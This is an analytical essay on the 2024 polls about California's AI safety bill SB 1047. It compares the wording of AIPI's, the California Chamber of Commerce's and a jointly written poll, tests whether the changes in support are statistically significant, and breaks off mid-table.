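Support for the bill rose across AIPI's three polls, from 59% to 65% to 70%. Lovely's claim that majorities for the bill "rose over time" fits these polls best, but it referred to six statewide polls that gave both sides' arguments. If the Action Fund's 77% in May is one of the six, that series starts with a fall.

To test the first step, from 59% to 65%, divide the change by its standard error, which is the typical size of a random difference between two such polls. AIPI's margins of 5.2 and 4.9 points correspond to standard errors of 2.65 and 2.50 (each margin divided by 1.96). The test statistic is then

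z = (65 − 59) / √(2.65² + 2.50²) = 6 / 3.65 ≈ 1.6.

Pollsters usually call a change significant only if its z is at least 1.96. If opinion had not moved, two polls like these would still differ by six points or more about one time in ten. Ignoring the weighting and treating both samples as simple random samples would give a z of about 2.8, wrongly making the rise appear significant.

Other results from the two polls make the rise look less like a swing toward the bill:

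| Result, % | 9 July | 4–5 August | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support the bill | 59 | 65 | +6 |
| Oppose the bill | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Not sure (August by subtraction) | 22 | 10 | −12 |
| Agree most with supporters' arguments | 57 | 70 | +13 |
| Agree most with opponents' arguments | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Support safety measures | 74 | 83 | +9 |
| Support cybersecurity requirements | 73 | 83 | +10 |
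| Support shutdown capability | 73 | 82 | +9 |
| Support liability | 70 | 80 | +10 |

Opposition rose almost as much as support. Among people who chose a side, the share in favor fell slightly, from 75% to 72%. The only clear change on the main question was the drop in "not sure" answers. With the same allowance for weighting, that drop has a z-score of about 4.5, far larger than chance would be likely to produce.

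Support for the four provisions that AIPI reported in both polls rose by nine or ten points each in under four weeks. This looks more like a change in how readily respondents gave a definite answer than like voters making up their minds as the bill got more attention. If voters had been making up their minds, some provisions would probably have gained more than others, depending on what the campaigns and the news were talking about. The question about arguments fits this explanation less neatly, because all of the movement there went to the supporters' side.

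The answer format could have produced such a change. In July the choices on the main question were "support", "oppose" and "not sure". AIPI's August release gives only the results for support and opposition. These leave out 10% to 28% of respondents, depending on the question, so people could apparently still decline to take a side. But AIPI might have made "not sure" less prominent, or split "support" and "oppose" into strong and weak versions, which makes it easier for a hesitant person to pick a side.

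The mix of people polled may also have changed. Between July and early August, support rose by one point among Democrats, 11 among independents and 13 among Republicans. A 13-point rise among Republicans would be surprising for a Democratic senator's bill. If a quarter of each sample was Republican, the margin of error on that change was about 14 points, so the rise could be noise. AIPI's overall margin of error also shrank, from 5.2 points in July to 4.9 in early August and 4.2 in late August. With about 1,000 people in each poll, this means the design effect fell from 2.8 to 2.5 to 1.8. Either the later samples needed less correction or AIPI corrected them differently.

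The last poll strengthens the case that support really changed. The rise from 65% to 70% is no more significant than the first one, with a z of about 1.5, but the whole rise from 59% to 70% has a z of about 3.2 and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. AIPI's headline for the late-August poll paired the 70% with a finding that voters would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. The American Prospect reported the 70% without the shares opposed and unsure, which would show whether the bill was winning people over or the "not sure" share was just shrinking again.

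September polls that asked different questions found no such rise. USC and its partner universities put support at 56.9%, lower than in AIPI's July poll, and the joint poll with Ball put it at 62%. Different wording could account for both figures, so support may still have risen in late August. But 28% of the universities' respondents were undecided, while the share answering "not sure" in AIPI's polls had fallen to 10% over the summer. If Californians had been making up their minds about SB 1047, fewer of the universities' respondents should have been undecided.

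## The California Chamber of Commerce poll of August 2024

Of the eight polls, only the Chamber's found more opposition to SB 1047 than support. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online for the Chamber from 9 to 12 August 2024, a few days after AIPI's second poll. The Chamber's poll found 46% opposed, 28% in support and 26% neutral, so 62% of those who took a side opposed the bill. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 21% of the sample strongly opposed and 11% strongly in support.

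### What respondents read, in order

The memo on the results, by Adam Rosenblatt, a partner at Bold Decision, gives the full wording of five questions. The first two were worded neutrally. Asked how much they had heard about AI recently, 42% of respondents said a lot and 45% said some. Asked for their general view of it, 33% were positive, 26% negative, 37% neutral and 4% unsure. Rosenblatt wrote that voters "generally feel positive about the topic", although only a third of respondents gave that answer.

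The third question was the first to include persuasive text. Respondents read that California had long been a world leader in high technology and that many people expected AI to improve consumers' lives. They also read that experts said AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and "up to 11 million new jobs" within five years. Asked how important it was for California to lead the AI industry, 80% said very or somewhat important.

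The jobs figure is very hard to believe. California had roughly 18 million payroll jobs in 2024, so adding 11 million in five years would mean growth of about 60%, and the state had only around a million unemployed people. Rosenblatt's memo doesn't identify the experts or cite a study. Other opponents of the bill were more careful with their forecasts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a separate, national organization, sent Newsom a letter, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that cites the consulting firm McKinsey for its estimate of how much generative AI will add to the economy.

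The poll then described SB 1047 in three sentences. The first described a law that would set up "a new California state regulatory agency" "to determine how AI models can be developed". According to the second, "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they failed to "implement orders from state bureaucrats". The third cited a warning from unnamed people that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state or the country.

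Respondents then had to say whether, "given everything you just read", they supported or opposed "a proposal like SB 1047". "Everything" could easily include the 11 million jobs. People who had just agreed that California should lead in AI were now reading about a law that might drive the industry away. The choices ranged from strong support to strong opposition, with "neutral" in the middle. Unlike the second question, this one had no "don't know" option, so people who didn't know probably chose "neutral".

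### No mention of safety

The question's biggest fault is that it left out the bill's purpose. Respondents did not learn that SB 1047 was about safety, that it would make companies test their largest models, or that anybody thought those models might help someone build a weapon. The word "safe" first appeared in the fifth question, on whether the federal or state level was better for AI policy, after respondents had already given their opinion of the bill.

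The Action Fund's question left out the bill's costs, but it did tell people what companies would have to do and why. A voter reading the Chamber's question couldn't tell whether the new agency would police biological weapons, prices or political bias. Most people would be wary of an agency, fines and job losses if they were told of no benefit. The 46% therefore measures opposition to a regulation with costs and no stated benefit, rather than opposition to SB 1047.

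### The "regulatory agency"

The poll ended three days before Wiener announced the August amendments, so the fair comparison for its wording is the 3 July version of the bill, then before the California Legislature. That version would have created a five-member Board of Frontier Models and a Frontier Model Division under it. Both would have been part of an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, but "a new California state regulatory agency" was a reasonable description for voters.

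The claim that this agency would "determine how AI models can be developed" overstated its powers. The Division could not have licensed a model, approved one for release or stopped a company from training one. It would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, published anonymized reports of safety incidents, advised the Attorney General and issued guidance. Developers would have written their own safety protocols and had a duty to "consider" guidance from the Division and other standard-setting bodies. The Division's one clearly binding power over developers' obligations would have been to set, from 2027, the amount of computing power that brought a model under the bill. This would have determined which developers had to follow the rules written in the bill.

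The Chamber could have cited better evidence than it did. The Division's standards could have included "more specific components of or requirements under" developers' duties, and the Division would have drafted proposed jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill. A company that ignored the Division's guidance would have had good reason to worry about a trial. So the Division would have influenced how companies developed models, though "determine" overstates that influence.

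The amendments then removed the Division and kept the board. Under the California Legislature's final text, the Government Operations Agency would instead write the regulations, subject to the board's approval. In late August, ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* still referred to "a new AI regulatory agency", with narrower responsibilities under the amended bill. The word "agency" was still defensible when the Chamber circulated its result on 28 August, but the description of the agency's job, already a stretch, had become less accurate.

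### Fines on "small startup companies"

The question's worst error is in its second sentence. In both its July and final versions, the bill covered a newly trained model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. No small startup could afford that. The claim would have been defensible without the word "small", because a large startup could afford it. ABC News, for example, called Anthropic a startup, and it was backed by Amazon and Google.

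The July version of the bill might have covered small companies in one case. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill therefore applied to fine-tuning whatever the cost, which Brookings counted among the misrepresentations of the bill. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, fine-tuning at the threshold would cost $30 million, far more than a small company could afford. But computing keeps getting cheaper. At a tenth of that price, the same fine-tuning would cost $3 million, and the bill might have covered a small company unless the Division raised the threshold. The opponents' complaint was valid as a concern about the future, and the August amendments addressed it by adding a $10 million minimum.

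The bill also capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a first violation, a company could owe $20 million, about the least that could count as "tens of millions", only if it had used at least $200 million of computing power. For a repeat violation, the threshold was about $67 million. Even if the bill had applied to a startup that had spent $5 million on training, the maximum fine would have been $500,000 for a first violation and $1.5 million for a repeat.

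The phrase "tens of millions" was accurate for a large developer. A second violation involving the cheapest possible covered model could have brought a $30 million penalty, and under the July version a court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, and attorney's fees.

The poll's stated reason for the fines was also wrong. The July version gave the Division no power to issue orders to a developer. A developer would have broken the law by neglecting a duty in the bill itself, such as writing a safety protocol, and the Attorney General would have had to sue to collect a penalty. A court could have ordered a developer to change, shut down or delete a model, but only if the model had already done harm, had been involved in theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The provision closest to an order from a bureaucrat would have required operators of very large computing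 clusters, which small startups do not run, to hand over customer records if the Division or the Attorney General asked.

The amendments made this part of the question less accurate still by limiting the percentage penalties to cases of actual or imminent harm.

Critics sometimes judged the poll against a later version of the bill than the one it described. In The American Prospect, Garrison Lovely responded to the poll's question by noting that the Attorney General could sue if a model had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The amendments added that limit, but under the bill as it stood when Bold Decision interviewed voters, the Attorney General could have sought a fine from a careless developer before anyone was hurt. Rosenblatt can't be blamed for omitting a limit that did not yet exist, but the Chamber was circulating the result almost two weeks after the bill had changed.

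### Companies leaving the state

The third sentence accurately reported what some people were arguing. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would encourage companies to leave and take their tax revenue with them. The poll's sentence could hardly have been false, since it included both "some say" and "potentially".

The prediction was weak, because a company could not have avoided the bill just by leaving California. According to The American Prospect, the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in the state. An AI company that moved to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the idea of an exodus when Lovely asked them, and one called it "complete nonsense". Their comments are weaker evidence than the bill's reach,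 because they were anonymous and researchers don't decide where a company has its offices.

Chamber of Progress did give a specific reason for companies to leave. Developers had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The bill contained this requirement on 9–12 August, and the amendments removed it. Neither objection rules out a different worry, that the cost of complying might have discouraged investment in large models generally, including in California, without any company moving.

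### How the result reached lawmakers

On the morning of 28 August, Gardiner and Korte reported in Politico's California Playbook newsletter that the Chamber was circulating a poll in which a plurality of voters opposed SB 1047 after hearing that it could push "investment and jobs away from California" through onerous requirements. Attentive readers could tell from this that the question was loaded, but not that it had mentioned small startups and bureaucrats or left out safety. Playbook had given less context in June, when it reported the Action Fund's 77% with none of the question's wording.

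According to Lovely, the Chamber had not published the full results when the newsletter came out and "quietly added" them that afternoon or evening. He obtained them and printed the whole question. Lovely was not neutral, since he also argued publicly for controls on AI. The American Prospect also corrected an earlier version of the article, which suggested that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz saw the data early. But the wording he printed matches Rosenblatt's memo.

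The delay mattered because the Assembly voted on the bill and passed it that same day. Members who saw the result in the newsletter that morning had no public copy of the question to check it against, though the Chamber may have sent some of them the memo directly.

The memo would have helped only readers who reached the questions. Rosenblatt did write that voters opposed the bill "when presented information" about it, but the heading above that sentence omits this condition and states that 46% oppose SB 1047. His executive summary goes further, reporting that likely voters "express great concern" that laws such as SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs and the economy. Rosenblatt attributed these concerns to respondents although none of the five published questions asked about them. Bold Decision had told respondents that some people feared for jobs.

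### The criticism and the Chamber's defense

Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and complained that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The second charge is too strong, because the July bill did include a new regulatory body and, for large developers, fines of tens of millions of dollars. But no version of the bill would have fined small startups for disobeying officials, and a voter might well have cared more about that than about anything else in the question.

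Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". She found it telling that even such leading questions had not produced a majority against the bill. The unnamed Democratic strategist who had defended AIPI's question to Lovely agreed that the Chamber's was "really badly biased". The strategist was surprised that opposition had reached only 46%.

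The point that the poll found no majority against the bill is weaker than it sounds, because a quarter of the sample chose "neutral". If the Chamber had forced a choice, as YouGov did in its second question a month later, opposition would very likely have passed 50%. Olle's complaint about leading questions also applied to her own side. Two weeks after the article, the national organization behind her group paid YouGov to ask about the bill with a paragraph that described the dangers of AI but none of the bill's costs.

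Rosenblatt did not comment in time for Lovely's article. Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and pointed to the text on financial penalties. The July version of the bill does include the penalties, as percentages. It does not mention bureaucrats, and the only orders it provides for are those of a court or, in a state of emergency, the governor. The word "startups" appears once, in a finding that the state should make sure they have access to AI innovation and computing power. The bill's language therefore supports the question's mention of an agency and, with some arithmetic, the amount of the fines, but not its description of who would pay them and why.

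### The opponents' best case

The Chamber could have made a better argument, which is that every regulation has costs, and voters who hear only about the benefits have not been asked whether they are worth it. The most widely quoted poll on the bill, the source of David Binder Research's 77% figure, mentioned no costs or objections. If a sponsor could publish results based on its own side's description of the bill, it is hard to see why an opponent should have been held to a higher standard.

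This complaint is fair about the Action Fund's poll but much less fair about AIPI's July poll, whose respondents had read that the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small developers hardest. Most of them supported it anyway. AIPI had therefore already presented the Chamber's main themes to voters, alongside the supporters' case. The Chamber's poll left out the supporters' case and turned a worry about small developers into a statement that they could be fined.

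The complaint also justifies telling voters about the many real burdens in the July bill. A pollster could have written an accurate question against the bill by mentioning that company officers would have to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, that companies would have to pay for outside audits from 2028, that the Division could charge them fees, and that a court could in some cases order a model deleted. Supporters would have wanted to add that perjury means knowingly lying, but the question would have been accurate without that.

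The poll could have mentioned small startups without misstating the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its letter that the bill might hinder open-source AI, which small businesses and startups use to compete with larger companies. On this view, the law would bind only the big developers, but startups would suffer because those developers would stop giving their models away. Whether that would have happened is debatable, but a pollster could have presented it to voters as an argument.

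### Whether it was a push poll

The Chamber's survey was not a push poll under AAPOR's definition, which is mass persuasion disguised as research. Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 people, within the usual range for a real survey, and asked some neutral questions. It was also an established research firm, and that November it helped survey voters on health insurance and ballot measures for the Chamber's *The People's Voice*. The survey does fail one of AAPOR's tests, that legitimate message tests usually cover more than one candidate or mention both sides of an issue.

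The number of people polled matters most. In 2017 Roll Call defended a Virginia poll against the same accusation by noting that calling 341 voters would be a very inefficient way to spread a message in a district where at least 10,000 people vote. The argument is far stronger for the Chamber's poll, which surveyed 1,005 people in a state with about 22 million registered voters, none of whom would vote on SB 1047.

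"Push question", the strategist's term, is the better name. Researchers use it for a loaded question inside a genuine survey. According to *Push polls*, a guide from the Insights Association, the market research industry's trade body, serious polls can include push questions with "explosive or even incorrect information". (Chamber of Progress lists the Insights Association among the bill's opponents, but the guide draws on a 2007 column and is not about SB 1047.) AAPOR's standard for message tests is stricter. It rules out false or misleading statements, and the sentence about small startups was both false and misleading.

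"Message test" is a more accurate description of the survey, but it doesn't fit completely. Pollsters testing a message normally ask for people's opinions before and after they hear it, to measure how many change their minds. Bold Decision's published questions include none about respondents' opinions of SB 1047 before the three sentences, so the results show what respondents thought afterward but not how much their views had changed. Rosenblatt described the published questions as highlights, so there may have been an earlier question that the Chamber didn't publish.

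The poll certainly used the Chamber's campaign themes. The Chamber later ran advertisements under the slogan "Keep California Leading the AI Race", which closely resembles the poll's third question and which it presented as a call for "pro-growth regulations". Testing a slogan on a thousand voters is fine. Apart from the false sentence, the Chamber's mistake was to present the result to legislators as Californians' opinion of the bill. If the poll put pressure on anyone, it was on the 80 members of the Assembly, through the published number.

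Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post based on anonymous sources on the side of the bill's supporters, describes the Chamber's poll as an attempt to "confuse people" and presents the joint poll of September as the supporters' response. AIPI instead attributed the joint poll to criticism of polls that, like its own, had found support for the bill.

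## The September 2024 poll written jointly by the two sides

By September 2024 each side had a poll that the other dismissed. Daniel Colson of AIPI and the Mercatus Center's Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, tried to resolve this by writing questions together. AIPI put them to 1,018 likely California voters through online panels on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. On the main question, 62% supported SB 1047 and 25% opposed it.

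The legislature had passed the bill two weeks earlier, and it still seemed unclear whether Newsom would sign it. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave the bill a 46% chance of becoming law until 17 September, when Newsom spoke of a "chilling effect" and they cut it to 20%.

### A critic as co-author

Ball explained his objections to the bill in a podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, released five days after the veto. He thought nobody could know in practice what "reasonable care" required of a developer, or when a model had "materially enabled" a disaster. He could not see how a company could release open-source versions of much more capable models under the bill. Because the bill covered any company doing business in California, he thought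 it came close to being a federal law, which gave members of Congress good reason to object.

He was a fairly friendly critic, though. He liked the requirement that developers publish their safety plans, and he thought audits and whistleblower protections might be worth passing separately. He also called some of the attacks on Wiener unfair.

Psychologists call this arrangement an adversarial collaboration, in which two researchers who disagree stop writing rebuttals of each other and design a study that both accept as a fair test. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did this in 1988, with Edwin Locke as mediator, to find out why their experiments on setting goals for workers kept giving opposite results. Much of the difference came from wording, because Erez had assigned goals in a curt instruction while Latham had given reasons. Daniel Kahneman later popularized the name, and in 2001 he and Ralph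 Hertwig used the method in a dispute over errors in judging probability, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their proposed protocol has both sides record in advance which results would change their minds, and it allows an arbiter to collect the data.

Colson and Ball followed only part of this model. They agreed on the questions, but AIPI ran the survey itself and mentions no arbiter or predictions in its release, so readers can't tell what result would have counted against either man's view.

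The release doesn't quote Ball on the result either. According to Mowshowitz, Ball held that voters' preferences should not determine whether the bill was good, which is consistent with accepting the 62%. Most of Ball's objections were about how the law would work, and a poll can't show whether courts would have found "reasonable care" too vague to apply.

### What changed in the wording

The table sets the main question beside the one AIPI had written alone in July.

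| | July | September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the bill | Number only | Number and full official title |
| Developers' duties | Safety tests | Safety protocols, audits, certifying compliance |
| Enforcement | Liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had not taken precautions | Civil actions by the Attorney General for violations |
| New state body | None mentioned | A board to regulate large AI models |
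| Opponents' case | Harm to innovation, fear mongering, red tape, companies leaving, small and open-source developers hit hardest | Power concentrated in the AI industry, because the bill would harm open-source AI |
| Supporters' case | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, need for precautions | Nearly the same |
| Length of opponents' and supporters' cases | 55 and 47 words | 37 and 39 words |

The description of the bill improved most. July's main question had not mentioned a new state body or audits, which voters wary of government might dislike. The new question included both before either side's arguments. The phrase about the board slightly overstated its role, since the board would mainly have approved regulations that another agency wrote. But Newsom's veto message similarly described it as a state entity to oversee the development of these models.

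The question also referred to developers of large AI models "in California", which made the bill sound narrower than it was. On the podcast, Ball said that the bill applied to "every AI company in the world". The line about civil actions for violations made the bill sound tougher than it was, because it left out the limits that the August amendments had put on penalties.

The September poll replaced the opponents' accusation of fear mongering with an argument about open-source AI. Opponents were now described as saying that open-source AI lets people outside the largest companies compete and do research, including safety research, and that a few firms would end up with more power if the bill discouraged companies from releasing open-source models. This was close to Ball's own view, and a better argument than any AIPI had attributed to opponents in July.

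The point about open-source AI was also harder to follow. Ball needed several sentences on the podcast to explain what an open-source model is, but the survey question used the term without explaining it. A respondent who had never heard of open-source AI would have had to weigh an abstract point about industry structure against one about biological weapons.

The new question also dropped the arguments about red tape and companies leaving the state, which made up most of business groups' case against the bill. An opponent from the California Chamber of Commerce would probably have kept those arguments and cut the sentence about open source.

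### A shrinking majority

AIPI asked two more questions about the bill. One gave fuller arguments from both sides and asked which side respondents agreed with more. In AIPI's summary, opponents argued that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that laws should deal with AI's current harms, and that the national government should handle long-term risks. The other question named prominent people and groups on each side.

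The table shows the results in percent. The first two "not sure" figures are calculated by subtraction, and the release gives no figure for independents on the second question.

| Question | For the bill or its supporters | Against | Not sure | Democrats for | Independents for | Republicans for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support or oppose the bill | 62 | 25 | 13 | 68 | 58 | 53 |
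| Which side's arguments | 54 | 28 | 18 | 61 | – | 46 |
| Which side, with names | 48 | 33 | 19 | 50 | 45 | 47 |

The lead of the bill's side fell from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. AIPI never asked the same question twice, so the decline doesn't show that voters liked SB 1047 less as they learned more, or that a longer campaign would have defeated it. A respondent could find the point about concentrated power convincing and still want the bill. Respondents had also read the main question before the others, and some may have leaned toward the opponents later to seem even-handed. To measure persuasion, AIPI could have given each version to a random third of the sample, about 340 people, or asked everyone at the end whether they still supported the bill.

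AIPI's earlier polls offer a limited comparison, because they also asked about the bill and then about each side's arguments. In both July and early August, fewer people sided with the opponents' arguments than opposed the bill, so asking about arguments doesn't seem to move people toward the opponents by itself. In September, more people sided with the opponents' arguments (28%) than opposed the bill (25%). The samples and some of the supporters' material differed between polls, but the most likely reason is that Ball supplied better arguments than AIPI had found on its own. This is probably the best evidence that the collaboration improved the poll.

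The main question, on which 62% supported the bill, included only one of the opponents' three arguments. Support might have been several points lower if the question had included the other two.

### Naming the supporters and opponents

The question that named supporters and opponents is the hardest of the three to interpret. According to AIPI's summary, the supporters' list included most of the state legislature, the *Los Angeles Times*, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. The opponents' list included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed, academic and civil society organizations, and many AI startups and investors.

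The question also changed the arguments. Supporters now argued that testing would protect the public while keeping California at the forefront of AI. Critics argued that burdensome rules and vague language could hurt startups and smaller companies and slow the state's technology sector. Because the question added both the names and these economic objections, which were missing from the main question, either could have caused the six-point drop in support from the second question to the third.

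The split by party suggests that people were reacting more to names than to arguments. Between those two questions, the supporters' side lost 11 points among Democrats and gained one among Republicans, narrowing the gap between the parties from 15 points on the main question to three on this one. If the complaint about burdensome regulation had caused most of the shift, one would expect it to move Republicans at least as much. Democrats, however, had just learned that Pelosi opposed the bill and Musk supported it. Some Democrats may still have cared about startups.

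The balance of the two lists is debatable. The supporters' list had Hinton and Bengio, and a legislative majority sounds more authoritative than a few politicians. But the opponents' list, at least as AIPI summarized it, left out the bill's most powerful opponents. According to the Guardian article on the veto, Google, Meta and OpenAI fiercely resisted the bill. Most of the Action Fund's respondents had distrusted technology companies on safety, so naming those three would probably have helped the bill. The phrase "startups and investors" describes the industry's side more sympathetically.

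### Misuse or concentrated power

Another question addressed the disagreement behind Ball's main argument. Asked which worried them more, 54% of respondents chose bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, 31% chose the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed-source models, and 15% picked neither.

AIPI presented this as a choice between safety and democratization, and on that reading safety won clearly. Still, 31% worried mainly about concentrated power, a large share for a concern that most of the summer's polls had hardly mentioned. Only 25% opposed the bill, so at least 6% of the sample had this worry and did not oppose SB 1047. That position is reasonable, since someone who distrusts Big Tech might well want the state to regulate it. To accept Ball's argument, that person would have to believe that regulating the largest developers would strengthen them, which is hard to establish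 in one sentence of a survey.

The question doesn't settle whether the bill was a good response to either danger. A voter could fear misuse and still think SB 1047 would do little to prevent it.

(AIPI also asked whether California or the federal government should take the lead, and California came out ahead.)

### How far the questions were fair

AIPI described the questions as balanced and accurate. Ball's involvement makes that claim more credible than it would have been in July, but there are several reasons to discount it a little.

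The main question opened with the bill's full title, which begins "Safe and Secure Innovation". Legislators choose such titles to attract support. Those words are hard to oppose, and a hurried respondent might take the title as a description of what the bill would do. The question quoted the title accurately, and Ball presumably agreed to include it, but the bill's number alone would have been enough.

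In the text that AIPI published, the opponents' arguments come first and the supporters' last, so respondents hear about cyberattacks and biological weapons just before "Do you support or oppose this bill?" July's question had the reverse order. According to Mowshowitz, AIPI randomized the order this time, which would cancel out any advantage of going last. AIPI's release doesn't mention randomization. If AIPI did randomize, the poll included a small split-ballot experiment, and publishing the results separately for each order would have shown how much the order affected the answers.

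The main question gave no dollar figures. It didn't say how much compliance might cost or how large a fine could be, which an opponent would have wanted included, and it left out the $100 million threshold, which would have told respondents that the bill spared small developers. These omissions hurt both sides, and it isn't obvious which side they hurt more. Any estimate of compliance costs would have been disputed, and two sides that had to agree on every word may have found it easier to leave money out.

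Ball's role seems to have ended with the wording. AIPI credits him with helping to develop the questions, and mentions no part for him in choosing the sample, weighting the answers or deciding what to publish. The fieldwork was in English only, whereas the Action Fund's poll had offered Spanish. AIPI weighted by the same factors as in July, but the weighting seems to have done much less. For 1,018 people a simple random sample would give a margin of 3.07 points, so if weighting accounts for the rest,

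design effect = (3.5 / 3.07)² ≈ 1.3,

compared with 2.8 in July. The sample was worth about 780 people drawn at random, more than twice as many as July's. This makes the September results more precise.

AIPI also wrote the headline, which said that 2.5 times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it. That was the ratio on the main question, but on the question with names it was about 1.5. The release described support on that question as "strong across party lines", when 50% of Democrats, 47% of Republicans and 45% of independents had sided with the bill's supporters. The release included all of these figures.

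The largest problem is that Ball was one person, and nobody had appointed him to represent the bill's other opponents. On the podcast, he described the opponents as ranging from techno-libertarians and academics who work on open-source AI to startups and their investors. Business lobbies and members of Congress also opposed the bill, and the opponents did not agree on what was wrong with it. Ball's main concerns were open source, vagueness and the proper role of the federal government. The main question included his concern about open source, and the other two came up later in the survey. AIPI's summary did not include one of his more technical points, that OpenAI's new o1 models had achieved top results but were apparently too small for the bill to cover. The omission is understandable, as the models had only just come out and few voters could have judged the point.

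A campaign strategist working against the bill would have written a blunter argument about jobs, fines and bureaucrats. The Chamber's poll a month earlier was an example of this approach, and it included a false claim about small startups. Ball's involvement made the opponents' case more accurate and very likely less effective. That makes the joint poll more useful for learning what voters think of the real arguments, but less useful for predicting how the bill would have done in a hard-fought referendum.

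### How people used the result

Supporters took the poll as an answer to the charge of bias. In his Guardian article of 16 October, Lovely pointed out that 62% were in favor even in a poll that a sympathetic pollster had written with an opponent of the bill. He was replying to prominent opponents' claim that "literally no one wants this", which any of the poll's three results would have been enough to refute. He didn't mention the other two results, 54% and 48%. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, reposted the article on its website.

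A widely read blog account from the supporters' side also gave only the 62–25 result and attributed the wording to "both sides," although neither the Chamber nor the technology companies had taken part.

Mowshowitz went further than Lovely, concluding that question wording had not substantially distorted AIPI's earlier results because the new result was so close to July's 59% to 20%. He wanted more polls of this kind, and thought people should remember this one the next time someone accused AIPI of slanting its questions.

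The similarity is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. The two polls differed by two points in net support, and the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points. A 10-point drop in net support caused by the new wording could easily have gone unnoticed. Choosing the July poll for comparison also favors his argument. Support was eight points lower than the 70% that The American Prospect reported for AIPI's late-August poll, a larger drop than chance would usually produce (z ≈ 2.9). The fairer wording may have caused that drop, or AIPI may have reached a different mix of people, and two separate samples can't distinguish between these explanations.

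Mowshowitz fully accepted one objection, that few voters had thought about the bill or cared much about it. But he still believed the bill's popularity explained the timing of the veto. Ball had suggested that Newsom probably announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game, when the fewest people would be paying attention, and Mowshowitz thought Newsom did so because he didn't want voters to notice.

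## How much of the gap question wording can explain

Net support for SB 1047 was +37 in the poll that Colson and Ball wrote together. It was +39 in AIPI's July poll and +40 in its early August poll. The one-sided questions gave much more extreme results, with +66 in YouGov's national sample and −18 in the Chamber's poll. David Binder Research published no figure for opposition, but it found 77% support, so at most 23% could have been opposed and net support was at least +54.

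The table compares the five descriptions of the bill that are available in full. It leaves out the early August poll because AIPI's release doesn't quote that poll's main question.

| | Binder, May | AIPI, July | Chamber, August | AIPI with Ball, September | YouGov, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests and safeguards, with the Attorney General holding companies accountable | Require safety tests, create liability for catastrophic harm | Create a regulatory agency, make small startups risk large fines | Require safety protocols, audits and certification, create a state board, allow civil actions | Same as Binder |
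| Dangers of AI | Financial system, power grid, biological weapons | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Same as Binder |
| Drawbacks of the bill | None | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Fines, bureaucrats, companies and jobs leaving | Harm to open-source AI, concentrated power | None |
| Order of arguments | Supporters only | Supporters, then opponents | Opponents only | Opponents, then supporters (as published) | Supporters only |
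| Earlier questions | Not published | None | Three, one of them promising jobs and investment from AI | None | None published |
| Third answer choice | Not published | Not sure | Neutral | Not published | Not sure |
| Sample | Likely California voters, phone and online | California respondents, online | Likely California voters, online | Likely California voters, online | Registered voters nationwide, online |
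| Net support | At least +54 | +39 | −18 | +37 | +66 |

Respondents who read only the supporters' case were the most favorable, those who read only the opponents' case were the least favorable, and those who read both were in between. The results for respondents who read both hardly differ, even though AIPI replaced most of the opponents' case between July and September.

If +39 is the baseline, the supporters' paragraph added 27 points and the Chamber's questionnaire subtracted 57. A result of +39 has more room to fall than to rise, which explains part of why the drop was larger. The Chamber's questions were also less accurate than the supporters' paragraph and included more persuasive text.

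These polls did not randomly assign respondents to different wordings. If they had, a difference too large to be sampling error would have to come from the wording. The polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer choices, so attributing the gap to wording requires ruling those out.

Comparing the polls also can't show the effect of anything they all left out. None of the five descriptions explained what the law would be without SB 1047. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) investigated whether a preference for the status quo could be one reason for the difference. If that preference affected answers about SB 1047, it could have affected every poll in the table.

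### Sampling error and the design effect

For a result near 50%, the margin of error in percentage points is

margin = 98 × √(*D* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of interviews and *D* is the design effect. With 1,000 interviews and *D* = 1, the margin is 3.10. AIPI's stated margin in July was 5.2. Because the margin grows with the square root of *D*,

*D* = (5.2 / 3.10)² ≈ 2.8.

If weighting is the whole explanation, AIPI's weights must have been very unequal. For example, if one respondent in ten counted nine times as much as each of the others, the design effect would be about 2.8. A few dozen people could then change the result noticeably. YouGov's weights ranged from 0.35 to 3.5, but most were near 1.

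The same calculation works for the other polls. The last column shows the number of interviews divided by the design effect, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same precision.

| Poll | Interviews | Margin if *D* = 1 | Stated margin | Implied *D* | Equivalent random sample |
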